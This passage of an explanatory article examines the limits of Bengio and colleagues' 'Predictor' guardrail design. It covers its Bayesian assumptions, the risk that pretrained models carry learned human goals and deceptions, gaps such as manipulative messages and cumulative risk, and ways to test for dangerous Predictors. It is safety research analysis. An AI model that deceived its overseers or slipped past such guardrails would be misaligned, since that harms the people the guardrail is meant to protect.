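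The design's hypotheses are programs of any length, so the true account of the world is very likely among them, though its weight could be minute. This avoids one weakness of the consensus method. But the Predictor does not keep a list of these hypotheses. Its accuracy depends on the assumption that, with enough training, it comes close to the exact Bayesian answer on nearly all the questions it is given in use. Bengio and colleagues accept that it may still be confident and wrong on rare questions; these could be the ones that matter most for a guardrail.

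Some parts of the design exist only as requirements, such as the algorithm that separates claims from facts, which nobody has yet supplied. The condition that training must be indifferent to consequences has a formal definition, and Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact Bayesian answer satisfies it. They also say the condition is hard to check from a trained system's behaviour, and that its relation to the plain rule against rewarding consequences needs more work.

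Starting from an existing language model would break one of the proof's assumptions. The specified Predictor does not begin as a pretrained model, because such a model has learned to imitate people, including their goals and deceptions. The short-term plan in 2025 was nevertheless to start from an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues think experiments on a converted language model could show whether the approach makes systems safer or more accurate. The theorem would not cover the converted model without a new estimate of how many dangerous Predictors there are at that starting point.

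The argument also leaves out much of what a payment company worries about, including errors caused by too little data or computing power, messages written to manipulate the system, and agents built on top of the Predictor. It measures harm by the exact Bayesian answer rather than by what actually happens, so a Predictor that lets through a new kind of fraud counts as safe if the data contain no hint of that fraud.

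Small risks can also add up. Suppose each released answer raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, far below any sensible threshold. If these increases add up, a thousand such answers multiply the odds by about 22,000, raising the probability from one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a separate check that the whole sequence of answers is acceptable, even for an ideal Predictor.

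Researchers were still building the system in November 2026, according to Be Giant. LawZero (2026) announced on 27 July that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential to training and evaluating core parts of the design at scale.

Researchers could use trained versions for a first test of the theorem's premises. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that $R$ is small, but finding none would prove much less. Random networks almost never have a low loss, so researchers can't draw a random sample from the relevant loss bands. They could instead repeat the whole training process and inspect the resulting Predictors. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of training runs produce a dangerous Predictor, they would need about 300 independent runs without one,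 and a reliable way to recognise a dangerous Predictor.
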